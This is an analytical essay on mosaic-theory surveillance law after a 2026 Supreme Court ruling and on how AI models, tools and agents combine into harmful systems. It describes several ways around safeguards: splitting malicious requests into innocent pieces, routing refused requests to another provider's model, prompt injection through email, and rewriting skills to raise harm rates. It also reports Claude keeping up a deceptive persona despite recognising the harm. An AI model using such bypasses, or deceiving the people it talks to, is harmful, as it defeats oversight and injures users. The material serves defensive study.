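The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant for a search. They don't need one to watch a car on a public road, because that isn't legally a search. Under the *mosaic argument*, collecting many such observations can be a search even if no single observation is, because together they can reveal what none does alone. For example, trips to a hospital every Tuesday for three months suggest treatment in a way that a single trip does not.

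In Knotts (1983), police used a radio beeper to help them follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, but left open whether more sweeping surveillance would be different. In Jones (2012), police put a GPS tracker on a suspect's car. The Court decided the case on the ground that this was a trespass, but five justices, in two separate opinions, thought the tracking invaded the driver's privacy. Samuel Alito, one of the five, reasoned that people had never expected police to record every movement of their car over a long period, because it was too difficult and expensive.

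Carpenter (2018) came closest to adopting the mosaic argument. Police investigating robberies ordered a phone company to hand over seven days of a suspect's location records without a warrant. Each record placed the phone only within an area of up to four square miles, but there were about 101 a day. The Court held that this was a search because people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". It did not decide whether police needed a warrant for records covering a shorter period.

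### What Chatrie decided

In 2019 a man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Virginia. Police obtained a warrant that ordered Google to search its users' Location History, a record of where each phone had been. Google first gave police anonymous data on 19 devices that had been within 150 metres of the credit union in the hour around the robbery. It then supplied two hours of movements for nine of the devices, and finally the names of three users. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

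On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that getting Location History data was a search. Location History recorded a phone's position to within 20 metres about every two minutes. This produced about 720 readings a day, slightly more than the phone company in *Carpenter* would have recorded in a week.

The government argued that two hours was too short to reveal much. Justice Elena Kagan replied for the majority that a single visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally can be private, and that police can choose the place and time that will reveal it. More fundamentally, the Fourth Amendment applies regardless of how much information police collect. Kagan wrote that the short period is "more a practical benefit to the government than a limit" because police can pick any two hours from a record of everything.

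The government also relied on the *third-party doctrine*, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company. The Court had applied it to bank records in 1976 and dialled phone numbers in 1979. The majority refused to apply it to Location History because location is far more revealing than those records and users don't share it in any normal sense. Google repeatedly urged people to turn the feature on, and often warned that their devices would not "work correctly" without it.

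Five justices joined this reasoning: Kagan, John Roberts, Sonia Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson. Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search, but he would drop the test of reasonable expectations and ask instead whether the data belonged to Chatrie. He thought it did, because Chatrie could edit, export and delete it, and Google's terms called it the user's information.

Alito, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett dissented. Thomas joined only the part of Alito's opinion arguing that the Court should not have decided the question in this case. Barrett accepted *Carpenter*, but thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements to Google.

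The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the warrant was valid. Jackson and Sotomayor would have ruled it invalid, at least for the second and third steps, because officers chose whose data to examine more closely without returning to a judge. The officers at first asked for further data on all 19 devices and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

Chatrie partly replaces the mosaic argument. In Carpenter, obtaining a week of records was a search because of what the records revealed together. Under Chatrie, taking even a brief extract from a comprehensive database of phone locations is a search. The ruling gives phone users more protection, but it doesn't resolve how courts should treat a mosaic that police build from several sources that each need no warrant.

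### Purchased data and cameras after Chatrie

The majority opinion concerns data that police "demand" and does not mention data that agencies buy, so agencies can still argue that they need no warrant for purchases. Privacy lawyers can respond that a phone user shares the data no more willingly when an app sells it than when Google stores it. Gorsuch's approach might help the user, but the result would depend partly on the app's terms, and many apps reserve broader rights to share data than Google did.

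Chatrie's effect on licence plate cameras is no clearer. NACDL, an association of defence lawyers, says that lawyers can invoke the ruling against camera networks because it recognises that even short-term surveillance can be a search. Writing for Flock, where he is vice-president for litigation, Goldsticker (2026) takes the opposite view in *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Means for ALPR Technology*, arguing that public roads remain different from private places. The opinion gives him some support, in that Kagan distinguished Knotts partly because the beeper followed a car on public roads, while a phone goes into homes and doctors' offices. But a national camera network also holds the kind of searchable record of past movements that worried the majority. At least one city, Newport, Kentucky, ended its trial of Flock cameras in July after reviewing the ruling, News From The States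 reported.

Lawfare, a legal affairs site, warned that location history combined with plate readers and CCTV could let the government follow millions of people. Police now need a warrant for location history, but the Supreme Court has given no rule for when, if ever, combining plate records with bank records and purchased data becomes a search.

### Where to draw the line

Critics of the mosaic argument say that courts cannot tell when a collection becomes large enough to count as a search. If six days of location data is allowed and seven is not, an officer might reasonably ask whether he can collect six days now and another six next month. The majority in Chatrie made the same point, but used it against the government. If collecting six hours of data did not count as a search, Kagan asked, could police request the morning and then, after a half-hour gap, the afternoon? Could federal and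 state investigators each request six hours?

Kagan's solution was to protect phone location data no matter how long a period it covers. This gives officers a clear rule before they act, which they would not have if the test depended on how much data they ended up collecting. Alito replied that this only replaces one problem with another, because courts must now decide which types of data are like phone locations. Card payments can also reveal a person's religion, politics and medical treatment, yet police still need no warrant for bank records. Alito asked about Amazon purchases, Google searches and payments by phone, and added that companies increasingly merge such data, which makes the types harder to separate.

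Alito is right about that difficulty, but a vague boundary doesn't make every case doubtful. In Jones, he concluded that four weeks of tracking was clearly too long, without saying exactly where the limit lay. Under Gorsuch's property test, courts wouldn't have to count days, but they would have to work out who owns each record. None of these approaches deals well with joined records, because a rule for each type of data is still a form of component review.

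### Approval before or judgment after

US courts usually rule on a search after it has happened, when a defendant asks them to exclude the evidence. They can then examine what the police did, but the ruling comes late. The Supreme Court decided Chatrie seven years after the robbery. By July 2025, Google had moved Location History onto users' own devices, and it says it can no longer search that data for the police. Chatrie himself may gain nothing, since courts can admit evidence that officers obtained in good faith under a defective warrant. Most people whose records police examine never face trial and may never learn of the search.

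Advance approval can prevent a harmful connection, and a law that requires it can give courts something to review before anyone is harmed. The German court struck down Hamburg's provision before the police had used it. But Hesse ran its platform for about a year before passing a specific law, and the court ruled five years after that. The effectiveness of advance approval also depends on who gives it. A Data Integrity Board belongs to an agency that may want the match, and a parliament may approve a broad power because it wants the police to have it.

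The two approaches can work together. Since the Supreme Court classed access to phone locations as a search, police generally need a judge's approval each time. But the judge sees one request and may not know which other records the police will combine with the phone locations. Hesse's interim rules came closer to checking the combination, because officers had to explain in writing why the data they used suited the crime they hoped to prevent. Private integrators face no equivalent requirement under any of these laws. The students behind I-XRAY needed neither a board's approval nor a warrant to link a face to an address.

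## What a model provider can and cannot review

Most developers of large AI models sell access through an *API*, a software link that lets a customer's program send requests to a model on the developer's servers and receive its answers. The developer can check the model, the customer, and the requests and answers, but the customer decides what else to connect to the model, as the students behind I-XRAY did.

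### What the provider checks

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it can help with dangerous work such as hacking or making biological weapons. They can't try everything users will. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. The answer helps them decide which requests to train the model to refuse and how closely to guard it.

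Model providers set usage rules that prohibit certain activities. Anthropic, for example, forbids surveillance and profiling without consent, and OpenAI forbids fraud. Both companies also refuse service in some countries. These rules give the provider grounds to close an account, though they don't stop anyone by themselves.

Customer checks are easier to get around than they seem. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes users who gained access using VPNs, false identities, resellers and stolen API keys (codes that identify a paying customer's programs). One reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from its rightful owner, so the provider may believe it is dealing with a respectable company.

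Providers also monitor their own traffic. Automated filters called *classifiers* flag or block suspicious requests, and investigators then look for a wider pattern. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators also use public information and leads from partners, and they ban the accounts involved.

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, to be carried out by a military institute, would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Investigators looked further and found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform disguised its location and used a service that does not store the content of requests. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Without the classifier,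 Anthropic might never have found the platform. But blocking requests did not stop the platform's users from getting answers, because its developers had added a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

### What the provider does not see

Some of a customer's data may never reach the model, so the provider cannot review it. Anthropic found that an Iranian user had Claude design parts of a mass surveillance platform that combined licence plate recognition with the interception of phone identifiers. Once finished, such a platform could match cars to phones without sending any records to Claude. The provider may also be unable to read data that does pass through the model, because some customers have agreements that nothing will be stored. In an extreme case, Anthropic could see none of the requests made to its version of Claude for the Pentagon.

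The provider also cannot see what happens to the model's answers after the customer receives them. Anthropic writes that its view of influence operations (covert attempts to sway public opinion) "ends once it's live". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking user who wanted help with password-stealing software. The model refused openly malicious requests, so the user asked for pieces of code that also have innocent uses, then probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI could not verify what happened outside its service.

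Even when a provider can see much of a customer's work, it sometimes can't undo the result. One Claude subscriber, probably a consultant in Mali, used the model to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks, recognises people by voice, and matches them against the national biometric registry. The subscriber also had the warrant requirement removed from the part that writes dossiers on phone numbers. Anthropic closed the account, but this did not affect the platform because it runs on language models installed on the customer's own computers.

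### Operations that use several companies' models

In its 2025 report, OpenAI wrote that it was increasingly finding people who appeared to use several AI models for one operation. An influence operation, probably from Russia, used ChatGPT to write prompts for what seemed to be other companies' video generators. A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords) and researched how to automate more of the work with the Chinese model DeepSeek. OpenAI could not tell whether they went ahead. OpenAI also learned from an Anthropic report that people it had banned the year before were linked to an operation Anthropic had exposed, a link neither company could have found from its own logs alone.

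In April 2026, Anthropic found a network of more than 20 dating apps that divided its work among three models. Over two weeks, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 invented people, and at least 25,000 real people talked to them. A small model from another provider suggested replies for human workers, who appeared among the fake profiles and handled video calls. An image model made the profile pictures. The image model's provider would have seen portraits, and the small model's provider would have seen short flirtatious replies.

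Anthropic says that the instructions given to its model looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and that the deception was not visible within any single exchange. This seems to understate slightly what Anthropic could see. The instructions told the personas never to admit that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, the model recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Anthropic therefore had access to some of the evidence, although only the operator could see the payments and the whole network.

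A provider sometimes learns about an operation mainly from its paperwork. In October 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts whose users were running a fake research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create the campaign's content.

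Other users add tools instead of models. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect a model to outside software and data, with whatever permissions the user grants. Anthropic (2025) describes a case in which someone used MCP to analyse data taken by password-stealing malware and to profile the victims. A state-sponsored group used MCP to turn Anthropic's coding agent into an autonomous attack platform, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. The law firm adds that capable attackers may choose other models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

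Research has also found that combinations of models can complete harmful tasks that the same models did not complete alone.

None of this shows how common such combinations are. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, and no provider can count operations that don't use its models. Google has a somewhat wider view than most. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on use of Gemini models and on the break-ins that Google's security firm, Mandiant, investigates for victims, so Google may see both what attackers asked Gemini to do and the damage they caused.

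### Gains from outside the model

Even a provider that could see all its traffic would have trouble predicting before release what customers will achieve. Goemans and colleagues use the term *non-model gains* for improvements in capability that don't come from a model's original training or the standard refinements that follow it. They describe three main sources:

- *Inference gain* comes from spending more computation each time someone uses the model, for instance by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts.
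- *Systems gain* comes from tools, specialised adjustments and surrounding software, including software that makes several copies of a model work together.
- *Asset gain* comes from something that the developer and its testers don't have, such as classified data or military hardware.

Testing before release can miss a capability that users later find through repeated attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, each attempt is independent, and the user can recognise a correct answer. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing no success, while a user who makes 100 has a 99.4% chance of at least one.

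Goemans and colleagues cite two measured examples from 2025. Researchers had a small model, Qwen3-4B, produce several solutions to a problem and repeatedly merge them into better ones. It then performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several prominent benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. Users can download both Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V3.2, so they can add the extra computation without any provider noticing.

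These results come from ordinary benchmarks and don't measure how much closer either model came to doing something dangerous. The Qwen model was also about six months newer than o3-mini, so some of its success may reflect better training. Goemans and colleagues ask for better measurements of non-model gains.

A well-known example of systems gain is Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. In 2024 it became the first agent based on a language model to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Such systems cost little compared with training a model, and anyone can copy a design once it is published. *More Is Not Always Better* found that some components help only alongside others, so a provider that tested each tool separately could wrongly conclude that a tool added nothing.

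Asset gain is the hardest to measure because the people with the secret data or equipment rarely let outsiders test it. A developer can work with a national security agency on an evaluation but may learn little about what another agency could do with different secrets.

### When responsibility would move to the integrator

Goemans and colleagues propose that the model developer remain responsible for assessing its model, including the effects of common tools and extra computation. Most companies that build on the model would have no duties beyond existing law. A language-learning app or a customer service agent rarely makes a model more dangerous, so requiring the same tests from its maker would be wasteful.

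When a company's system is significantly more capable than the model inside it, as a third-party coding assistant might be, the system's provider would take on at least part of the responsibility. It could run its own evaluations and add safeguards, as model developers do. The model's developer would help by explaining what its tests covered and where they fell short. This seems fair, since the company that built the system can test it as a whole. But nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, and a model developer has an obvious interest in sharing the responsibility.

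The proposal sets no threshold for a "significant" gain. It also measures danger by how far a system extends what AI can do, which suits hacking and weapons better than surveillance. I-XRAY used a language model to pick names out of web pages, a task well within the model's known abilities. A regulator looking for systems at the frontier of AI would probably have overlooked I-XRAY.

The paper acknowledges that the few integrators that matter are hard to find, and suggests watching public benchmark rankings, GitHub and social media for new techniques. That would work for a start-up that wants publicity, but the people in Anthropic's report did not enter competitions. One French-speaking activist built a search engine that joined tens of millions of leaked records, including national health identifiers, with files the activist had stolen from political organisations. Anyone who reached the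 site could search by name for people linked to a political movement. The activist worked alone and ran the whole campaign on stolen API keys, so would not have appeared on a list of Anthropic's largest or riskiest customers.

Suspicious affiliations are also an imperfect guide to dangerous work. When Anthropic searched 30 days of biology-related activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

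### Where to intervene

People who study AI risk disagree about how much a safeguard on the model can achieve. Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, argues that a sound model can still do harm in an institution with bad incentives or weak oversight, so regulators should ask who is using a system, where and for what purpose. Among other examples, he cites a hiring tool that marked down applicants from women's colleges. This is weak support for his view, because the tool itself was defective, and a tester could have found the bias by submitting pairs of similar CVs.

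The providers' reports offer better evidence for Terren's side. Anthropic caught a Russian buyer using Claude to obtain goods for military customers through intermediaries in China and Hong Kong. It noted that each request, such as asking a supplier for a price, seemed mundane. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to a Russian propaganda network had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X. One had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The model's contribution was much the same in each case, so OpenAI concluded that the difference in views probably came from audience size.

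The opposing argument is that many systems depend on a few advanced models, so a safeguard on one model can protect against every system that uses it. Goemans and colleagues discuss this as an objection to their own paper, and concede that most impressive examples of systems gain used models at or near the frontier. Providers can also act early. A model provider may see the people running an influence operation choose targets and draft material, while a social network usually sees the operation only when the posts appear.

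Anthropic has some evidence that safeguards on models work. Its classifiers restricted a researcher who was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals to its weakest models, and the company judged that the help those models gave was mainly clerical. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but did less well when the user split the work into smaller tasks. These are the company's assessments of its own safeguards, and it can't know what the same people asked of other models.

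A case from October 2025 is a better test, because the operation's later progress came to light. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report, which showed that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The same user's reports on other operations mentioned locally run models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. The refusal did not prevent the campaign, but hardly anyone saw the posts that OpenAI could find. According to the user, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. This later safeguard may have achieved more than the model's refusal.

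How much a provider's refusal achieves depends on the task. Controlling a model blocks a capability only if no combination of other systems can produce it without that model or, in Spera's terms, if the model belongs to every minimal unsafe set for the capability. Many models can write a hostile tweet or translate a message, and so can a person. Far fewer can help an expert with advanced virology, so a refusal there hinders the user more. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reported that OpenAI mostly saw hackers and propagandists use ChatGPT to improve methods they already had, which suggests that many could have managed without it. The advantage of controlling the strongest models also shrinks as downloadable ones catch up through better training or extra computation.

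Anthropic has reached a similar conclusion about biology. Its classifiers let through two projects on venoms and toxins, which could have led to either medicines or weapons, because the text of a request does not show what the user intends. The company now thinks that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users that check their institutions and retain some data. A provider running such a programme would review part of the system around its model, but this would do little against the chikungunya platform unless the competitor that received the platform's refused requests had a similar programme.

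## How agents combine tools, permissions and other agents

A company that builds on a model decides what to connect to it, but an agent's user can keep adding connections for months afterwards. The students behind I-XRAY had to write code to join their components, whereas an agent's user can usually connect tools with only a few clicks, and the agent works out how to use them together.

### Connectors and skills

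A *connector* is software that gives an agent access to a tool, account or data source, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The user signs in to the account and approves a list of permissions. The service then issues a *token*, a digital key that lets the connector access the account again without a password.

A *skill* is a package of instructions for a particular kind of task. It typically includes a file describing its purpose and use, plus any scripts the agent may need (Wang, Qian and colleagues, *When Safe Skills Collide*, 2026). Users download skills from public registries such as ClawHub, where community members publish them.

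Separately granted permissions add up because they all go to the same agent. An agent with one skill that reads files and another that contacts websites can do both in one session. Wang and colleagues call this a worst case, since some systems isolate skills from one another or ask the user before each action. But the approval screen for a new connector normally lists only what that connector will do, not what it makes possible when combined with existing connectors.

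Skills can also affect each other through the text they produce. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) gives the example of a security check whose output makes a later installation look approved. The same two skills might never interact in another task, so a reviewer who reads each skill separately cannot see the problem.

### Three ordinary permissions

Suppose an accountant connects an agent to her clients' files so it can find invoices. She also lets it read incoming email and send replies so it can answer routine questions. Thousands of people might reasonably want the same arrangement.

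A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. If a stranger's email contains an instruction, the agent may follow it, a problem known as *prompt injection*. The agent could then look up a client's bank details and send them to the stranger.

Removing any one of the three permissions stops this theft. Without access to the files and other private data, the agent has nothing worth stealing. If it can't read text from strangers, outsiders can't give it instructions, and if it can't send messages, it can't pass the data on. The programmer Simon Willison named the combination the "lethal trifecta". In Spera's terms, it is a minimal unsafe set of permissions.

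One product can supply all three. An email connector can read an inbox that anyone can write to and that holds private messages, and it can usually send replies. A reviewer who counts products would find only one and might conclude that there was no combination to examine.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers recognised the underlying problem long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there.

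The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to save the notes to that file. The customer didn't have permission to change it, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

The compiler was a "confused deputy". It had authority from both Tymshare and the customer, but could not specify which one it was using. Checking for forbidden file names would not have helped much, because someone would have had to update the list whenever a sensitive file appeared. Tymshare let programs choose between their two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. The last version of the rule for opening a file that Hardy wrote down contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

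His solution was to replace file names with references that both identify a file and grant access to it. Engineers call such a reference a *capability*, which is unrelated to the word's use for what an AI system can do. The customer would have to give the compiler a reference to the output file, and he could not give it one for the billing records because he never had one.

The accountant's agent is in the same position as the compiler. It has her authority to open client files, and it reads a stranger's text that suggests what to do with them. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends Hardy's remedy for agents. To answer one client, the agent could receive references only to that client's invoice and address. This works well for a narrow task. But if the accountant asks the agent to sort out all her overdue accounts, nobody knows in advance which files it will need, so she may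 have to grant broad access again.

### How often harmless skills combine badly

Wang and colleagues collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub and used a scanner to label each one with up to eight powers, such as reading files or starting programs. They listed ten dangerous combinations of these powers. The 651 skills that matched none of these combinations on their own form 211,575 possible pairs, and the scanner flagged 47,075 of those pairs (22%).

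Most of these warnings were false. Two language models and a human reviewer examined 200 of the matches, and the weighted results suggest that 18.2% of all matches were real risks (95% interval 11.3 to 27.4). If that rate also holds for pairs, which can match several combinations at once, about 4% of all pairs were dangerous. Someone who installed ten of these skills at random would have 45 pairs, of which the scanner would flag ten on average. About two of those ten would be dangerous.

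The researchers then asked models to download a program and run it, while showing them pairs of skills that together provided both abilities. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in all nine trials, Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight and refused in one, and Sonnet 4.6 always refused. Six other models, tested separately, complied in 11 of 18 trials with a dangerous pair, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 17 of 18 with no skills at all.

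The pair of skills did not cause the Claude models to comply, since the request was explicit and the models already had a command line, which is enough to download and run a program. A better way to test combinations would be to give the agent a harmless request and check whether the skills lead it to cause harm.

### The October 2026 study

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Runaway Reaction*. They define an agent's set of skills as safe only if every ordered sequence the agent could make from the skills' capabilities is safe, using each capability at most once. A skill that can only read has one sequence, and so does a skill that can only send. Together they have four, all of which must be safe: read, send, read then send, and send then read.

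Both skills in a safe pair must therefore be safe, but two safe skills can still be unsafe together, because neither may be able to "read then send" on its own. Spera's three-point proof reaches the same conclusion without considering order. Considering order gives the reviewer many more cases to check. If two skills have three capabilities each, with none shared, each skill allows 15 sequences, but the pair allows 1,956.

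The test set drew on 4,000 public skills and covered eight harmful behaviours, including stealing passwords, installing a hidden way back into a computer and destroying files. For each behaviour, the researchers chose 70 pairs with complementary capabilities, 560 in all. They ran the pairs in a sealed environment and counted a success only if the harm actually occurred there. They also tried rewriting the skills to make the harm more likely. These are the average rates when the prompt helped to connect the two skills without openly asking for the harm:

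| Skills used | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both unmodified | 27.9% | 9.7% |
| First skill rewritten | 47.1% | 19.3% |
| Second skill rewritten | 37.9% | 14.4% |
| Both rewritten | 73.8% | 32.1% |

The theft of keys to remote computers accounts for more than half of GPT-4o-mini's successes with unmodified skills. Without it, the success rate falls to about 5%. GPT-4o-mini also dates from 2024, so its results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

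The clearest evidence that combinations matter comes from prompts that mentioned only a harmless task. With these prompts, unmodified pairs of skills chosen for a harmful behaviour produced it in 17.0% of trials, compared with 3.1% for random pairs. Zhou and colleagues describe the success rate with such prompts as low, but the rate in their table is 52.3% when they rewrote both skills. None of these rates measures how often ordinary users encounter harmful behaviour, because the researchers searched for suitable pairs.

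Three commercial scanners that check one skill at a time passed about 98% of the original skills and still passed between 92% and 97% after the rewriting. One of them, SkillSafe, was supposed to reject unsafe rewrites during the experiment, yet its pass rate fell from 98.2% to 93.8%. Either the researchers applied the filter inconsistently or the scanner gave different answers at different times. The study did not test whether a detector that examines skills together would have worked.

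### The Drift breach

A connection can expose many organisations even if nobody tricks an agent. Salesloft's AI chat agent, Drift, answers visitors on customers' websites. Many customers connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep sales and support records, and Salesloft held the tokens for those connections.

The Record reported that an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, from March to June 2025. The intruder later got into Drift's cloud systems, stole the tokens, and used them between 8 and 18 August to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*.

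Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published an unusually detailed account of its own case. The intruder entered the company's Salesforce account on 12 August, spent several days studying it, and on 17 August copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft cut the connections on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not learn that it was affected until 23 August. It found 104 Cloudflare access tokens in the stolen text, where customers had pasted them while asking for help. Cloudflare replaced them all and found no suspicious use.

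The theft had spread from Salesloft to Cloudflare, and could therefore have spread to Cloudflare's customers. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, concluded that the thief mainly wanted credentials of this kind. They also found that the thief had used tokens from Drift's email connection to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

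A reviewer would have found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that customers who enabled Drift had extended their trust to Salesloft's cloud, though most of them probably saw only an approved app. Salesloft's security failed and the connections spread the damage, so this was not a case of safe components forming an unsafe whole. A thorough vendor security review of Salesloft might have caught the weakness, but no review of a single company would have revealed that one supplier held credentials for hundreds of others.

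The pattern recurred in June 2026 at Klue, a market intelligence company. Millward (2026) reported in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* that an intruder reached customers' Salesforce data through Klue's connections. According to Poireault (2026), in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*, at least five of the affected customers were cybersecurity firms.

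In June 2025 the work-management company Asana found a bug in its MCP connector for AI agents that could show one organisation's data to users in another. The bug affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reported that the exposure lasted a month.

### Limiting which powers an agent holds

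The simplest defence is to keep dangerous powers apart. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties in a session: it processes untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. The accountant's agent has all three, so a person would have to approve its actions.

Software can check such a rule when a skill is installed. Wang and colleagues built a checker that takes less than a millisecond to compare a new skill with those already installed. The larger drawbacks are lost functions and false alarms. In their sample, 869 of the 1,520 skills (57%) matched a dangerous combination on their own, so a strict ban would remove more than half of the registry. The checker would also miss any danger outside its ten combinations.

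The rule of two does not prevent every harm. An agent without access to private data could still follow a stranger's instruction to delete something. Users who have to approve dozens of messages a day may also stop reading them.

### Access that depends on earlier access

David Brewer and Michael Nash proposed a more flexible kind of rule in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), designed for consultants who advise competing companies. A consultant may start with any client, but after opening one bank's files may not open a rival bank's. The consultant may still open an oil company's files, because the oil company does not compete with the bank.

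Brewer and Nash also restricted writing, because information can travel indirectly. Suppose one consultant works for Bank A and the oil company, and another for Bank B and the same oil company. If the first copies Bank A's secrets into the oil company's files, the second can read them. Under their rule, a consultant who can read one client's confidential files may not write to another's.

A similar rule for agents could let the accountant's agent read strangers' emails and open client files, but block outgoing messages once it has done both. She could still use all three permissions in separate tasks. The rule needs a reliable record of what the agent has read, including in earlier sessions if the agent has a memory. If the agent passes data to a second agent, it has to pass on the record too. The rule can also block legitimate work, such as answering a new customer's question with a figure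 from the files.

### Tracking where data came from

A third approach labels each piece of data with its source. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system called CaMeL that divides the work between two language models. One receives the user's request and writes a plan as a program. The other reads untrusted text but cannot use tools. A conventional program carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks the user's rules before any data leaves the system.

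In the accountant's case, the stranger's email could not add a step to the plan. If the plan called for sending a client's bank details, the program would check whether the recipient was allowed to receive them. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. It also used nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive.

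Someone still has to write the rules, and a rule that allows too much will let the data through. CaMeL also can't guarantee that the text it reads is true, so a deceptive email could still produce a misleading summary that the accountant might act on.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *The AI Safety Paradox* argues that developers should rely on controls like these instead of trying to make every model behave perfectly. It compares a model to a bank teller who follows the rules while unknowingly helping a fraud, and points out that banks also monitor transactions and set limits. The comparison is good, but the essay also suggests, without evidence, that attention to individual models could be harmful. In the trials by Wang and colleagues, whether the agent tried to run an unknown program depended on which model it used, so a developer has reason to want both a model that refuses and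 a system that limits the damage when it doesn't.

### Standards for agents

Standards for connecting agents are more advanced than standards for deciding what to connect. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents find one another and exchange tasks, both make combinations easier to build. MCP's authorisation rules cover one connection at a time, so whoever runs the agent must decide which permissions are safe to combine.

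OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists the ten main risks of agent skills. Wang and colleagues used this list when choosing their dangerous combinations. In early 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, began an initiative on agents, including their security and identity. Reliable identities would help an investigator find out whose agent did something, but would not show whether the agent's permissions were safe together.

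### Agents with different owners

In the accountant's case, one person could at least list all the agent's permissions. When her agent hires another company's agent, which then hires a third, there may be no list of all three agents' permissions.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind, suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear as a *patchwork* of narrower agents that trade services and have general ability only as a network. AGI usually means a system that can do any task people routinely do, and most safety research assumes that one developer will build it and can test it.

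In their example, several agents produce a financial report. One agent divides up the work, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse trends. The first agent then writes the summary. The example illustrates the mechanism, but it is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because a single agent with search, document and coding tools could do the whole job.

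The economic argument is stronger. A frontier model costs too much for most routine tasks, so businesses have a reason to use cheaper specialist models and software that sends each task to the right one. Agents can also exchange information faster than people can, and common protocols reduce the cost of connecting them. Tomašev and colleagues think the change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduces much better software for distributing tasks. The change might go unnoticed at first, because there would be no single new model to test.

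The paper also cites the limits of individual agents, but that part of its argument is dated. It says that most models could handle software tasks that would take a skilled person less than three hours. The evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026. As single agents improve, fewer tasks require a group, though differences in price could still favour specialists.

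### Safeguards for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection:

- *Market design* would confine agents to a controlled environment with monitored links to the outside. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and a permanent log would record its transactions. Agents would post a deposit before risky work, and automatic brakes would slow or stop trading if activity became abnormal.
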